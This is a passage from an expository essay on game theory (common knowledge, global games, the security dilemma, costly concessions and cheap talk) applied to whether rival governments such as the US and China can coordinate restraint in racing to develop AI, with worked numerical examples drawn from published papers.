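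But things look slightly different to different people. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, he can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. He knows that if it does, she can't rule out that it looks 298 cm to him. If it did look 298 cm to him, he couldn't rule out that it looked 297 cm to her. After 200 such steps, the chain reaches 100 cm, so Roman and Columba do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. The argument works even if each knows exactly how tall the mast looks to himself or herself, because it relies only on their not knowing exactly how tall it looks to the other.

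The philosopher Daniel Immerman has replied that the chain often has gaps. If both contestants knew that someone had stolen every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm, they could not reason downward one centimetre at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people often have knowledge of this kind.

Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that the contestants lack common knowledge in the usual sense, but argue that they have it in Lewis's sense, which concerns what people have reason to believe. The scene in front of Roman gives him reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that Columba has reason to believe it, and so on. He can't rule out that the mast is 299 cm tall, but that doesn't give him a reason to believe that it is. Lederman's chain consists of possibilities that nobody can exclude,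 and together these don't give anyone a reason to believe that the mast is short.

This explains well why the height of the mast seems public. It is less useful to rival governments, which often can't rely on the shared standards of reasoning that Bozdag and Roy assume. Reasons to believe also vary in strength, and a government deciding whether to show restraint has to judge whether its reasons are strong enough.

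Lederman's argument shouldn't stop the contestants from pressing their buttons. The possible prize is ten times the possible loss, so a contestant who is sure that the mast is taller does well to press if there is at least a 1 in 11 chance that the other contestant will too. Lederman doesn't think that coordination needs common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attributes the failures in the coordinated attack and the electronic mail game, in a companion paper, to the assumption that everyone's rationality is common knowledge.

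Relaxing that assumption makes a large difference in the restraint game. Suppose South thinks there is some chance that North restrains whenever it knows of danger, whether or not restraint is in its interest. With unlimited replies and c = 3, a chance of about 37% is enough for South to restrain when it receives the warning, even if it hears nothing after its own reply. A North that restrains only when it is in its interest can then do so as soon as it gets that reply.

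### What this implies for a hotline

A hotline has to make each government confident enough that the other has understood the warning and will act on it, which doesn't require common knowledge. If North wants to be surer that its warning has arrived, repeating the warning works better than waiting for a chain of confirmations. If North sends three copies over independent lines, each with a 10% chance of failing, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one arrives. Confirmations do no harm if they come after both governments have decided what to do. If the governments have to wait for confirmations before deciding, they should agree beforehand which message is the last.

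Agreeing to ignore a missing reply probably isn't enough. At c = 3, a government that expected a reply and didn't get one would have good reason to break the agreement, though at c = 10 it could keep the agreement.

A timestamped message is more useful if both governments know the maximum delivery time. A telephone call is even better, because each side can hear the other respond. A third party could also warn both governments at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) analyses such a mediator and finds that the players can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. In the restraint game with c = 3, sending a warning to each government would be enough if each warning independently had at least a 2/3 chance of arriving, because a government that received its warning could then be sufficiently confident that its rival had received one too.

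All these calculations assume that South believes every warning it receives. North's computer sends a warning only when the danger is real, but a government might send a false one to slow its rival down.

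## When each side has only its own uncertain evidence of the danger

In the electronic mail game, North knew how dangerous the technology was and only had to tell South. Governments usually have to estimate a danger, each from its own tests, spies and advisers. Even good estimates will differ slightly, and these differences can rule out joint restraint at levels of danger where both countries would gain a great deal from it.

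A global game is a coordination game in which each player sees the payoffs only through a private, noisy signal. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that a little noise can leave only one reasonable outcome in a two-player game that would otherwise have two equilibria.

### How racing spreads

Suppose the danger cost c is the same for North and South, but neither can observe it. Each gets an estimate that may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. All errors in that range are equally likely, and the two countries' errors are independent. Before receiving its estimate, each country considers all values of c within a wide range equally likely. As before, a country does better by showing restraint only if it believes the probability that its rival will show restraint is at least 2/c.

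1. A country with an estimate below 2 races, because even certainty that its rival would restrain would not be enough.
2. A country with an estimate of exactly 2 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. If it is lower, the rival races. The country can therefore be at most 50% confident of restraint, so it races too. A country with an estimate of 2.1 can be at most 88% confident, and it needs 95%, so it also races.
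3. By the same calculation, any country with an estimate below about 2.13 races. Each country can work this out about the other, so a country at 2.13 is now in the position that the country at 2 was in before. Repeating the step moves the edge of the racing region to about 2.2, then to 2.3, and so on.

Wherever the edge is, a country on it can be at most 50% confident that its rival will restrain. That is too little until 2/c falls to 1/2, which happens at c = 4. Racing therefore spreads from 2 all the way to 4. (With these errors it stops at 3.97, because a rival's restraint is itself a sign that the danger is slightly higher. The gap vanishes as the errors shrink.)

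Suppose the true danger is 3 and both estimates are exactly right. Joint restraint would give each country 5 and joint racing gives each 2, yet both race. North knows that the danger is at least 2.9. It also knows that South's estimate is at least 2.8, so it knows that South knows the danger is at least 2.7. Each further order of knowledge lowers this bound by another 0.2. The countries therefore have fifth-order but not sixth-order knowledge that the danger is above 2, where joint restraint could be stable. More accurate estimates would add orders of knowledge but would not change the region in which the countries race. The danger would become common knowledge, and joint restraint an equilibrium again, only if the errors disappeared altogether.

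Game theorists call the outcome that survives risk-dominant. When both players face the same payoffs, as they do here, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to race or show restraint. Joint restraint is better for both countries than joint racing at any level of danger, but restraint becomes risk-dominant only when the danger reaches 4.

Leaders can end up racing without going through this long chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that a much simpler procedure gives the same answer. A player estimates the state of the world, assumes the other player is equally likely to choose either action, and chooses the best action on that assumption. A government that knew nothing about its rival's intentions might well think this way. In the restraint game, it would race at any estimate below 4.

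### No danger guarantees restraint

In the example that van Damme and Carlsson used, two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does, and not investing pays nothing. A player should not invest if θ is below 0 and should invest if θ is above 1, whatever the other player does. A player whose signal of θ is just above 0 should also not invest, because the other player's signal may well be below 0. Repeating this argument rules out investing at signals below 1/2, and the same reasoning downward from 1 rules out not investing at signals above 1/2. The standard proof that only one equilibrium survives needs both extreme regions to be possible, however unlikely. It also assumes that each player's incentive to act rises with the state and with the chance that others act. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends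 the proof to any number of players and actions, although the surviving outcome may then depend on details of the noise.

The restraint game has no upper region, where a country would restrain whatever its rival did. A country that restrains while its rival races loses 2 however great the danger is, so restraint has no starting point from which to spread to lower estimates. Restraint becomes possible at about 4, because it is an equilibrium for both countries to restrain whenever their estimates are above that level. But racing at every estimate is also an equilibrium, so even a danger of 40 would not guarantee restraint.

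This changes if two reckless AI projects are more dangerous than one. Suppose one racer causes each country a loss of c, and two racers cause each a loss of 1.25c. Restraint is then best above c = 8, even if the rival races. The argument for restraint extends downward from 8, the argument for racing extends upward from 2, and they meet at 3.2. If c were 5, both governments could be sure that it was well below 8, and the argument would still lead them to restrain.

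### A report that both sides can read

The countries might tell each other their estimates. Morris and Shin find that honest talk can work in the investment game if a player who stays out doesn't gain from the other's investing. In the restraint game, however, a country that races gets 2 more if its rival restrains. Each country would therefore like to convince its rival that the danger is high, and of its own intention to restrain, whatever it actually intends.

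A trusted outside body could help more. If it publicly announced that the danger is exactly 3, joint restraint would again be an equilibrium, as it was before the countries had to rely on private estimates. Joint racing would also be an equilibrium, so the announcement would not determine which outcome they reach.

Real reports are inexact, but they still affect what each country expects of the other. Suppose the report has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 and each country's private evidence has a typical error of 0.5. The report puts the danger at 6, North's own evidence points to 3.5, and North combines the two into an estimate of 4. It then expects South's private evidence to point to about 4, and South's estimate, after reading the report, to be about 4.4. If each country restrains itself when its estimate is above 4, North is 77% confident that South will do so, well above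 the 50% it needs. If the report had put the danger at 2 and North had still arrived at 4, its confidence would have been only 23%.

The report therefore has more influence than its accuracy alone would justify. Morris and Shin measure this by how far a player's private signal would have to move to cancel a change in the public signal. In their investment game, with the same errors, the private signal may have to move nearly twice as far as it would if the player did not care what others did.

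If a public report is accurate enough compared with private evidence, both outcomes become possible again. For the investment game, Morris and Shin find that there is a single equilibrium whatever the report says if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π,

where σ is the typical error of private evidence and τ that of the public report. With σ = 0.5 and τ = 1 the left side is about 0.14, far below the limit of 6.28. With both errors at 0.1 it is about 67, and some reports then allow more than one equilibrium. When the errors are small, halving the error of the public report means that the private error must fall to about a quarter to keep a single equilibrium.

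Public information can also do harm when it is wrong. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) describe people who each choose a number, wanting it to be close both to the truth and to the numbers that others choose. Let α be the precision of the public signal, β the precision of each private signal (precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error), and r the weight that people put on matching each other. In equilibrium, the public signal gets a weight of

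α/(α + β(1 − r)).

If the public and private signals are equally precise and r = 1/2, people give the public signal a weight of 2/3, although weighting the two equally would bring them closest to the truth on average. Any error in the public signal misleads everybody in the same direction. With r = 3/4, adding a public signal one tenth as precise as the private ones raises the average squared error by about a third.

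Svensson (2005) replied that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. The formula supports him, since making the public signal more precise does harm only if r is above 1/2 and the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as the private ones. Svensson also notes that when public and private signals are equally precise, people do better than they would with no public information.

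Rival governments have even less reason to worry about overreacting, because both countries in the restraint game gain when both show restraint. In the 2002 model, by contrast, one person's gain from matching the others is another's loss, so society gains nothing when people agree. The main worry for governments would be a report that understated the danger, because it would make each less confident that the other would show restraint, even if both privately knew the danger was greater.

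It also matters who sends the public signal. Malis and Smith (2019), in *A global game of diplomacy*, consider citizens deciding whether to rebel while a foreign leader decides whether to visit their government. A leader who visits loses reputation if the government then falls, so a visit suggests that the leader expects it to survive. Precise public information usually allows several equilibria, but here it comes from a leader with a stake in the outcome. If that leader is very well informed, only one equilibrium remains, in which the citizens stay at home if the leader visits and rebel if not.

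### What students did with private hints

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested how behaviour changes when public information replaces private hints. They found only small differences, although the theory allows for large ones.

The working paper *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) reports 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students. Each student made 160 choices between A and B. A paid a fixed 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. B paid Y points if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer students B needed. In most sessions, B needed 10 of the 15 students when Y was 40 and 5 when Y was 60. In 13 sessions, everybody saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private hint within 10 points of Y.

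B is like restraint because it is risky to choose alone but better for everyone if enough people choose it. Nearly all students chose A at low numbers and B at high ones. The table gives the average number at which they switched from A to B in the later rounds of each half. It covers first-time participants in the sessions with the requirement just described.

| Payoff from A | Switching points possible in equilibrium when all see Y | Observed when all saw Y | Predicted with private hints | Observed with private hints |
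|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 76 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| 50 | 50 to 76 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

The prediction for private hints was almost exactly right when A paid 20, but students were much less cautious than predicted when A paid 50. Public information made students slightly bolder. Across all sessions, it lowered by 2.45 points the value of Y at which B began to succeed, which raised the chance of success by about 3 percentage points. Groups that all saw Y settled quickly on a common switching point. Their results were if anything slightly easier to predict than those of groups with private hints, although the existence of many equilibria might suggest erratic results.

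Heinemann and colleagues could explain most of the choices made with public information by assuming that each student thought every other student had about a 2/3 chance of choosing B. They chose this figure after seeing the data, so it needs testing elsewhere. In the restraint game, a country with that much confidence in its rival would show restraint when c is at least 3, instead of at least 4.

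Experience also mattered. Students who began with the half in which A paid 50 had usually seen B succeed with fewer participants. When the payoff from A then fell to 20, their groups succeeded with B at values about 5 points lower than groups that had begun with A paying 20, a difference about twice the effect of public information. Early success may have made them trust the group more.

Other experiments had similar results. Heinemann and colleagues report that Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found no significant difference between private and common information in a simpler game with only five possible states. They also describe experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which pairs reached the best joint outcome even under unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after practice in easier games. The pairs' success is mildly encouraging for two rival governments. But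 students who chose A gained nothing when others chose B, whereas a government that races does better if its rival holds back.

### Weapons, greed and fear

The theory also bears on deterrence. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) describe two armed groups that decide in each period whether to stay at peace or attack. A group that surprises a peaceful rival gets a payoff of F, and its victim gets S. If both attack at once, each gets W. Of these three outcomes, striking first is the best and being surprised is the worst, so F > W > S.

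Let P be the value of lasting peace. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as P is at least F, so that neither gains by attacking a peaceful rival. What a victim would suffer makes no difference, because in such a peace nobody expects to be a victim. If each group has its own slightly noisy estimate of the benefits of peace, however, and the groups are equally armed, peace can last only if P is at least

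F + (W − S).

The extra term is the loss a group avoids by attacking when its rival is about to attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call this the preemptive motive and distinguish it from the predatory motive for attacking a peaceful rival. The term remains in the formula no matter how small the noise becomes.

The restraint game gives the same result. Racing brings 2 − c against a restrained rival (the predatory motive) and 2 against a rival who also races (the preemptive motive). Their sum falls to zero at c = 4, while the predatory motive alone falls to zero at c = 2. As in the restraint game, simultaneous attack is always an equilibrium, so the formula only determines when peace is possible.

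More weapons make war worse for everyone and therefore reduce F. But they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, which raises W − S. In the following illustration, peace is worth 10:

| Weapons | F | W | S | F + (W − S) | Can peace last with noisy estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 9 | 6 | 5.5 | 9.5 | yes |
| Intermediate | 8 | 5 | 2 | 11 | no |
| Overwhelming | −49 | −49.5 | −50 | −48.5 | yes |

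Without noise, peace could last in all three cases. With noise, it breaks down when the groups have intermediate weapons, because each has so much to fear from a surprise attack. Overwhelming weapons restore peace as long as the attacker cannot disarm its victim, because war is then ruinous whoever starts it.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel wanted to reconcile two common views, that nuclear weapons helped prevent direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Their model fits both, though they do not test it against data on wars.

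Contrary to the usual argument for a balance of power, unequal groups may stay at peace where equal ones would fight. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one. This holds only if the weaker group can still do serious harm to an attacker. The prospect of late peacekeeping can encourage aggression by making war less harmful to the attacker, but it can also reduce the fear of being attacked. It is most likely to help keep the peace when the advantage of striking first grows as the war goes on.

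Protecting a country that restrains alone would have a comparable effect in the restraint game. If some arrangement raised that country's payoff by 1, the point at which restraint becomes possible would fall from 4 to 3. With common knowledge of the danger, that point would be 2 with or without the arrangement.

### When the rival's motives are obscure

In the models so far, the noise has been small, so each country has known almost exactly what the other stands to gain or lose. Baliga and Sjöström (2009) argue in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* that such precise knowledge is implausible for many conflicts. In their model, each side knows its own hostility but may be very unsure of the other's.

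To apply this to the restraint game, suppose both countries know that the danger cost is 4, but each knows only its own gain from racing. Each country's gain is equally likely to be any value from −1 to 6. A country with a gain above 4 races whatever it expects its rival to do. Baliga and Sjöström call such a player a dominant strategy hawk. A country with a negative gain, perhaps because its public strongly opposes racing, shows restraint whatever it expects, and is a dominant strategy dove. Each country has a 29% chance of being a hawk and a 14% chance of being a dove.

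Because its rival may be a hawk, a country can be at most 71% confident that the rival will restrain. With a danger cost of 4, it races if its gain is above about 2.9. Each country therefore races with a probability of at least 45%, which leads countries with gains above 2.2 to race as well, and so on. Because the rival may also be a dove, a country is at least 14% confident of restraint, so it restrains if its gain is below about 0.6. This makes others slightly more confident of restraint, so countries with somewhat higher gains restrain too. Both lines of reasoning converge on a threshold gain of 4/3, above which countries race and below which they restrain. Each country then races with a probability of two thirds, though most of those that race would have preferred joint restraint.

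If the possible gains ranged from −2 to 5 instead, doves would be twice as likely as hawks, and each country would show restraint with probability two thirds. There is a single outcome in these cases only because the uncertainty is large. If everybody knew that the gain was between 1 and 3, there would be no hawks or doves, so both joint restraint and joint racing would be equilibria.

Baliga and Sjöström also allow the two sides' motives to be related. For example, two countries that want the same oil field may both be unsure how much oil it holds. A country that has reason to think the field is rich will suspect that its rival thinks so too, and will expect more hostility. A government that believes AI will bring a huge strategic advantage could reason the same way about its rival. This can strengthen the spiral of fear, but if the motives are very closely related, each side learns so much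 about the other from its own motives that there may again be several equilibria.

Evidence that rules out only the most hostile motives can reduce the chance that a country races by more than it reduces the chance that the country is a hawk. Suppose North and South could both show that their gains from racing were no higher than 5, making the range −1 to 5. The chance that a country is a hawk would fall by 12 percentage points, from 29% to 17%. The chance that it races would fall by 17 points, from 67% to 50%, because some countries that had raced only out of fear would now restrain.

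## The security dilemma and proof of defensive intent

A government that could show it had no wish to attack would make its rival less likely to engage in an arms race. This is hard to show because the steps a state takes to protect itself often look like preparations for attack.

In an extreme case described by Thomas Schelling, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether small fears multiply like this between people who reason well. His answer, in the version that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling, 1980), is that they usually don't, as long as both sides can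 see how large the original danger is.

In his example, each of two countries gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A country that attacks by surprise gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Each country may also attack through madness or by mistake, and both know exactly how likely this is.

| Chance that each country attacks irrationally | Payoff if both plan to hold back | Payoff from attacking a rival that plans to hold back |
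|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A country has enough reason to attack first once the risk of being attacked exceeds 50%. If the original risk is 20%, neither country has enough reason to attack, and both can see this. Neither has to fear a pre-emptive attack, or fear that the other fears one, so fear adds nothing to the original risk. If the original risk is 80%, both attack at once, and the fear of attack has turned a risk into a certainty.

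Fear builds up gradually if people act out of nervousness. Suppose two armed men each have a 10% chance of shooting, plus half of the other's chance. Each man's chance then rises from 10% to 15%, then to 17.5%, and settles at 20%. If each man adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead, it climbs to 100%. Schelling found a mechanical version of this in warning systems. A country that sets its radar to raise the alarm on weaker evidence is harder to surprise, but also more likely to launch an attack because of a flock of birds. Its rival then has a reason to make its own radar more sensitive. These adjustments may settle down or escalate.

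Schelling also showed that a country can gain by making itself less able to attack. Suppose one country has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally and the other a 20% chance. The steadier country prefers to strike first, so its rival does too, and both get a payoff of 0. If everyone could see that the steadier country was incapable of a surprise attack, it would have no reason to strike. Both would plan to hold back, and the steadier country's payoff would rise to 0.08. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

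### Telling a shield from a sword

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) traces the idea to John Herz and Herbert Butterfield, who introduced it in the early 1950s. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is.

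The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when a state does better by launching a surprise attack than by defending its territory. In Acharya and Ramsay's account of Jervis's argument, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma if attack has the advantage and in a coordination game if defence does.

The second variable is whether other states can distinguish preparations for defence from preparations for attack. If they can, a state that only wants safety can buy fortifications, and its neighbours will learn something about its intentions from the purchase. If they can't, even purchases meant for defence alarm them. The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, because a frightened state then has to prepare in the same way as an aggressor.

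Even a defensive system can threaten an adversary. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, discuss President Reagan's plan for a missile defence that would protect American cities. The defence would have made the United States less willing to make concessions, so Soviet challenges would have been less profitable. It would also have made the United States less afraid of war, so the Soviet Union would have had more reason to fear American challenges.

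Jervis thought that spirals of fear happen partly because leaders do not understand them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) agree in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that rational states should be able to avoid an arms race if they have common knowledge that both prefer joint restraint, but argue that states seldom have this knowledge.

### How a peaceful state comes to look hostile

Andrew Kydd built this uncertainty into a formal model in 1997. As Baliga and Sjöström describe it, some states in the model are greedy and want war, while others are security seekers and want peace. Each state knows its own kind but not its rival's.

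The restraint game can show how such uncertainty produces a spiral. Suppose the danger cost is 4, so North needs to be 50% confident that South will restrain itself. North thinks there is a 70% chance that South is a security seeker. It then sees South buy more weapons. A greedy South would certainly buy them, but a security-seeking South would do so only if it feared North.

1. Suppose North realises that it may look threatening, and thinks a secure South would be frightened enough to buy weapons half the time. The chance that South is secure then falls from 70% to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or 54%. If a secure South can still be expected to restrain, North can restrain too.
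2. Suppose instead that North assumes South knows North is peaceful. It thinks a secure South would have only a 10% chance of buying weapons. The chance that South is secure falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.30), or 19%, and North races.

North sees the same purchase in both cases and starts with the same opinion of South. The difference comes from what North believes South thinks of it. A government that assumes its good intentions are obvious will mistake a rival's fear for greed, and if it responds by building up its own arms, it gives the rival good reason to be afraid.

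### What a concession has to cost

South might try to reassure North by giving something up. Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, argues that such costly gestures can reassure. According to Acharya and Ramsay, Kydd shows that trustworthy states can often set themselves apart from untrustworthy ones, and can reduce even very high distrust to a manageable level.

But a concession doesn't work just because it requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a secure South has the usual gain of 2 from racing, while a greedy South values victory so much that its gain is 6. Each type gets 5 from joint restraint and 1 from joint racing. A greedy South that persuaded North to hold back would race alone and get 7.

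A concession that would change North's choice from racing to restraint is therefore worth 4 to a secure South and 6 to a greedy one. If both kinds lost the same amount by conceding, a greedy South would make any concession that a secure South would. To separate them, the concession has to make a secure South lose less than 4 and a greedy South lose more than 6. Giving up equipment that is useful mainly for attack might meet this test, since a state that never planned to attack loses little by it.

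Real concessions rarely separate secure states from greedy ones completely. Suppose North thinks there is a 30% chance that South is secure. South makes a concession that 90% of secure states would make but only 20% of greedy ones would. North's estimate rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. A second, equally informative concession would raise it to 90%.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions of this sort. In December 1987 he signed a treaty with the United States abolishing a class of land-based missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many of them as the United States did. A year later he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, and would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. An army planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so withdrawing them looks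 like good evidence of defensive intent.

But the Soviet economy was in trouble, and even a hostile government might have decided it could no longer afford such a large army. If 60% of greedy states in that position would have made the same cuts, the estimate in the example would rise only from 30% to 39%. The dispute over what Gorbachev proved is largely about what share of greedy states would have done so. Even if he had no choice, though, the withdrawal made a surprise attack harder, so his concessions could make the West safer without settling what he wanted.

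South, for its part, has to judge whether North took the concession as reassurance or as a sign of weakness.

### When talk alone can prevent an arms race

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström show that cheap talk, meaning messages that bind no one and that states can send without sacrificing anything, can sometimes make an otherwise certain arms race unlikely. This is surprising because every state would like its rival to disarm and would say whatever was most likely to bring that about.

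In their model, two countries each decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows only its own cost of building. In one example that fits the model, this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A country that doesn't build while its rival does loses 10, and a country that builds while its rival doesn't gains 0.4 before costs. A country whose cost is below 0.4 therefore builds whatever it expects its rival to do, and there is a 5% chance that the rival's cost is that low.

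That 5% is enough to make everyone build. A country that expects at least a 5% chance of facing new weapons will build if its own cost is below about 0.9, which raises the chance to 11%. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 18%, then 27%, and eventually 100%. Schelling's countries avoided this because each could see how dangerous the other was. Here neither can, so both build, even though there is a 90% chance that both would have preferred joint restraint.

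Suppose each country first calls itself a hawk or a dove. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race would still be certain if tough countries said "hawk" and peaceful ones said "dove". Talk can prevent the race only if the very tough countries, which have the lowest costs of building, say "dove" along with the high-cost countries, which Baliga and Sjöström call normal. The fairly tough countries in between say "hawk".

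| What the two countries say | What they do |
|---|---|
| Both say "hawk" | Neither builds |
| One says "hawk", the other "dove" | Both build |
| Both say "dove" | Normal countries hold back and very tough ones build |

A fairly tough country mainly wants to match its rival, so it says "hawk". This leads to more arms races, but the country then always knows what its rival will do. A very tough country plans to build weapons anyway, so it says "dove" to keep its rival unarmed. A normal country also says "dove" and accepts some risk of being cheated. Because the fairly tough countries say "hawk", fewer of the countries that say "dove" are likely to build out of fear, and this stops the spiral.

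With the numbers above, their equations give the results in this table. Only the advantage of building alone changes from row to row.

| Chance that a country would build whatever its rival did | Both hold back without talk | Both hold back with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | never | 44% of the time |
| 1% | never | 65% of the time |
| 0.1% | never | 86% of the time |

This is a large improvement, but talk makes an arms race unlikely only if truly aggressive countries are very rare. The countries may also ignore each other's messages, and then both build. Some normal countries will be cheated in any arrangement where talk helps, because an aggressive country has no reason to reveal itself.

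Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three kinds of behaviour. Before the First World War, Britain proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, and Germany responded like a hawk. In 1935 Hitler played the dove by agreeing to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, though he did not intend to keep to it. The 1963 nuclear test ban may have been a case of sincere doves on both sides. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. Baliga and Sjöström chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases illustrate it but do not test it.

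Other research also suggests that diplomatic language carries information. A state that comes to see another as hostile may find new allies, build arms or strike first. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, includes these responses in a model of crisis bargaining and finds that cheap talk between adversaries can change their beliefs about each other's intentions.

### When talk fails

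Acharya and Ramsay reach a much less hopeful conclusion. In their model, the countries are unsure about shared conditions, such as whether current military technology favours attack. Each gets a private signal about these conditions that may be slightly wrong.

We can take the payoffs from the restraint game. Suppose the danger cost is 1 if technology favours attack and 3 if it favours defence. At 1, both countries race, and at 3, each holds back only if it is at least 2/3 confident that the other will too. Racing spreads from signals that favour attack to signals that favour defence, much as it spread in the global game with North and South. In that game, racing stopped spreading at a danger cost near 4, because the required confidence kept falling as the danger cost rose. Here the required confidence never falls below 2/3, so both countries race whatever their signals.

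This happens even when the signals are excellent. If a country's signal is thirty times the largest possible error, the country is certain that both would return restraint, certain that its rival is certain of this, and so on for about thirty orders, yet it still races. Acharya and Ramsay offer the result as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them, not as a claim that leaders think in thirty steps.

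They then let the countries talk. In one version of the model, which resembles the electronic mail game, no exchange of messages ever leads to restraint. In two others, talk fails if only one country can speak and has a finite number of messages. They also prove that talk fails in these two versions when both countries can speak, each has two messages, and restraint is very risky. In the restraint game, this proof would apply if each country needed more than 7/8 confidence in its rival. They leave the question open for a danger cost of 3, where 2/3 confidence is enough.

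The two papers reach different conclusions because their countries are unsure about different things. In Baliga and Sjöström, each country is unsure about its rival's private costs and motives, and its own motives reveal nothing about the rival's. Different kinds of country therefore want different things from a conversation, and a fairly tough one will give up the chance to deceive its rival in return for knowing what the rival will do. In Acharya and Ramsay, the countries are unsure about a fact that affects them both, and countries with almost the same signal want almost the same things from a conversation. Suppose a country with the least favourable signal at which it would restrain does so after hearing a reassuring message. A rival with a slightly worse signal plans to race, but it would send the same message because it also gains if the other country holds back, which makes the message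 worthless.

Talk can work even when the countries' situations are related, as in an example by Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris that Acharya and Ramsay mention. So the contrast between related situations in one model and independent ones in the other isn't a sufficient explanation. For talk to work, the countries' reasons for wanting restraint must differ enough that they choose different messages.

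Private talks may help if Washington and Beijing mainly doubt each other's motives. If they are mainly unsure whether AI favours the attacker, they probably need technical evidence that both can see and trust.

### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

Offensive realists doubt that any of this can give a state enough security. John Mearsheimer, whom Acharya and Ramsay cite as an example, argues that fear of each other's intentions can prevent cooperation even between two states that only want to be safe. A government can't know what its rival intends, and even if it could, the rival might have a different leader in a few years.

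Acharya and Ramsay think their results show that this position is logically consistent, but they don't fully endorse it. Their model doesn't show how often states are in the situation it describes. They think it fits the lead-up to the First World War, when governments were unsure about the advantage of attacking, better than the lead-up to the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. Joint restraint can also return as an equilibrium in their model when it is less risky.

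A state also doesn't need to know its rival's intentions for certain. Suppose the danger cost is 4 and North is 80% confident that South is secure and would restrain, but thinks that a secure South has a 10% chance each year of turning greedy. Without new evidence, North's confidence falls to 52% after four years and below the required 50% in the fifth. With a danger cost of 10, it would stay above the required 20% for thirteen years. Reassurance can therefore still be useful even though South might change, but that possibility is a good reason to keep collecting evidence and to prefer concessions that take a long time to reverse.

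A more serious problem is that reassurance can be the wrong policy. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström distinguish aggression caused by fear from aggression caused by a lack of fear. When two states are bargaining over territory and war would be very costly, each may be tempted to seize something and leave the other to choose between giving way and fighting. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960 because he expected the United States to back down. Reassuring such a rival could encourage it. In the restraint game, by contrast, reassurance helps unless the rival would race anyway.

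### The dilemma applied to AI

An exchange between researchers at the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University applies the security dilemma to AI. Sisson, on the American side, proposed a way of ranking AI-related military crises so that the American and Chinese governments could decide which to deal with first. Xiao (2025) replied in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the two governments must first escape the security dilemma. There is no binding treaty on AI, and each government suspects the other. The United States says its export controls protect national security, while China sees them as an attempt to hold back its development. Xiao concludes that each side's efforts to protect itself have left both less secure.

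Jervis's second variable makes the problem harder than Xiao's account suggests, because defensive and offensive work on AI look so alike. A system that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into its rival's. Satellite pictures of a data centre do not show which use its owner intends, or whether its computers are running safety tests or training a more powerful model. A government that expanded such work purely for protection would have trouble proving that this was its purpose.

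Xiao recommends that the two countries stop treating their competition as a fight for survival, agree on red lines, keep official channels open in a crisis and work together on AI safety. Much of this is what game theorists call cheap talk. It could still help if each side mainly doubts the other's motives, but a government that secretly meant to race could agree to most of it while giving up little.

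Limits on computing power would be stronger evidence if inspectors could check them, because they would hinder a racing government much more than one that meant to hold back. Sharing safety methods is closer to Schelling's padlock. It would reduce the danger from a rival's mistakes even if it proved nothing about the sharing government's intentions. However, methods that also made AI more capable could help the rival to race.

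## How public events and rituals create common knowledge

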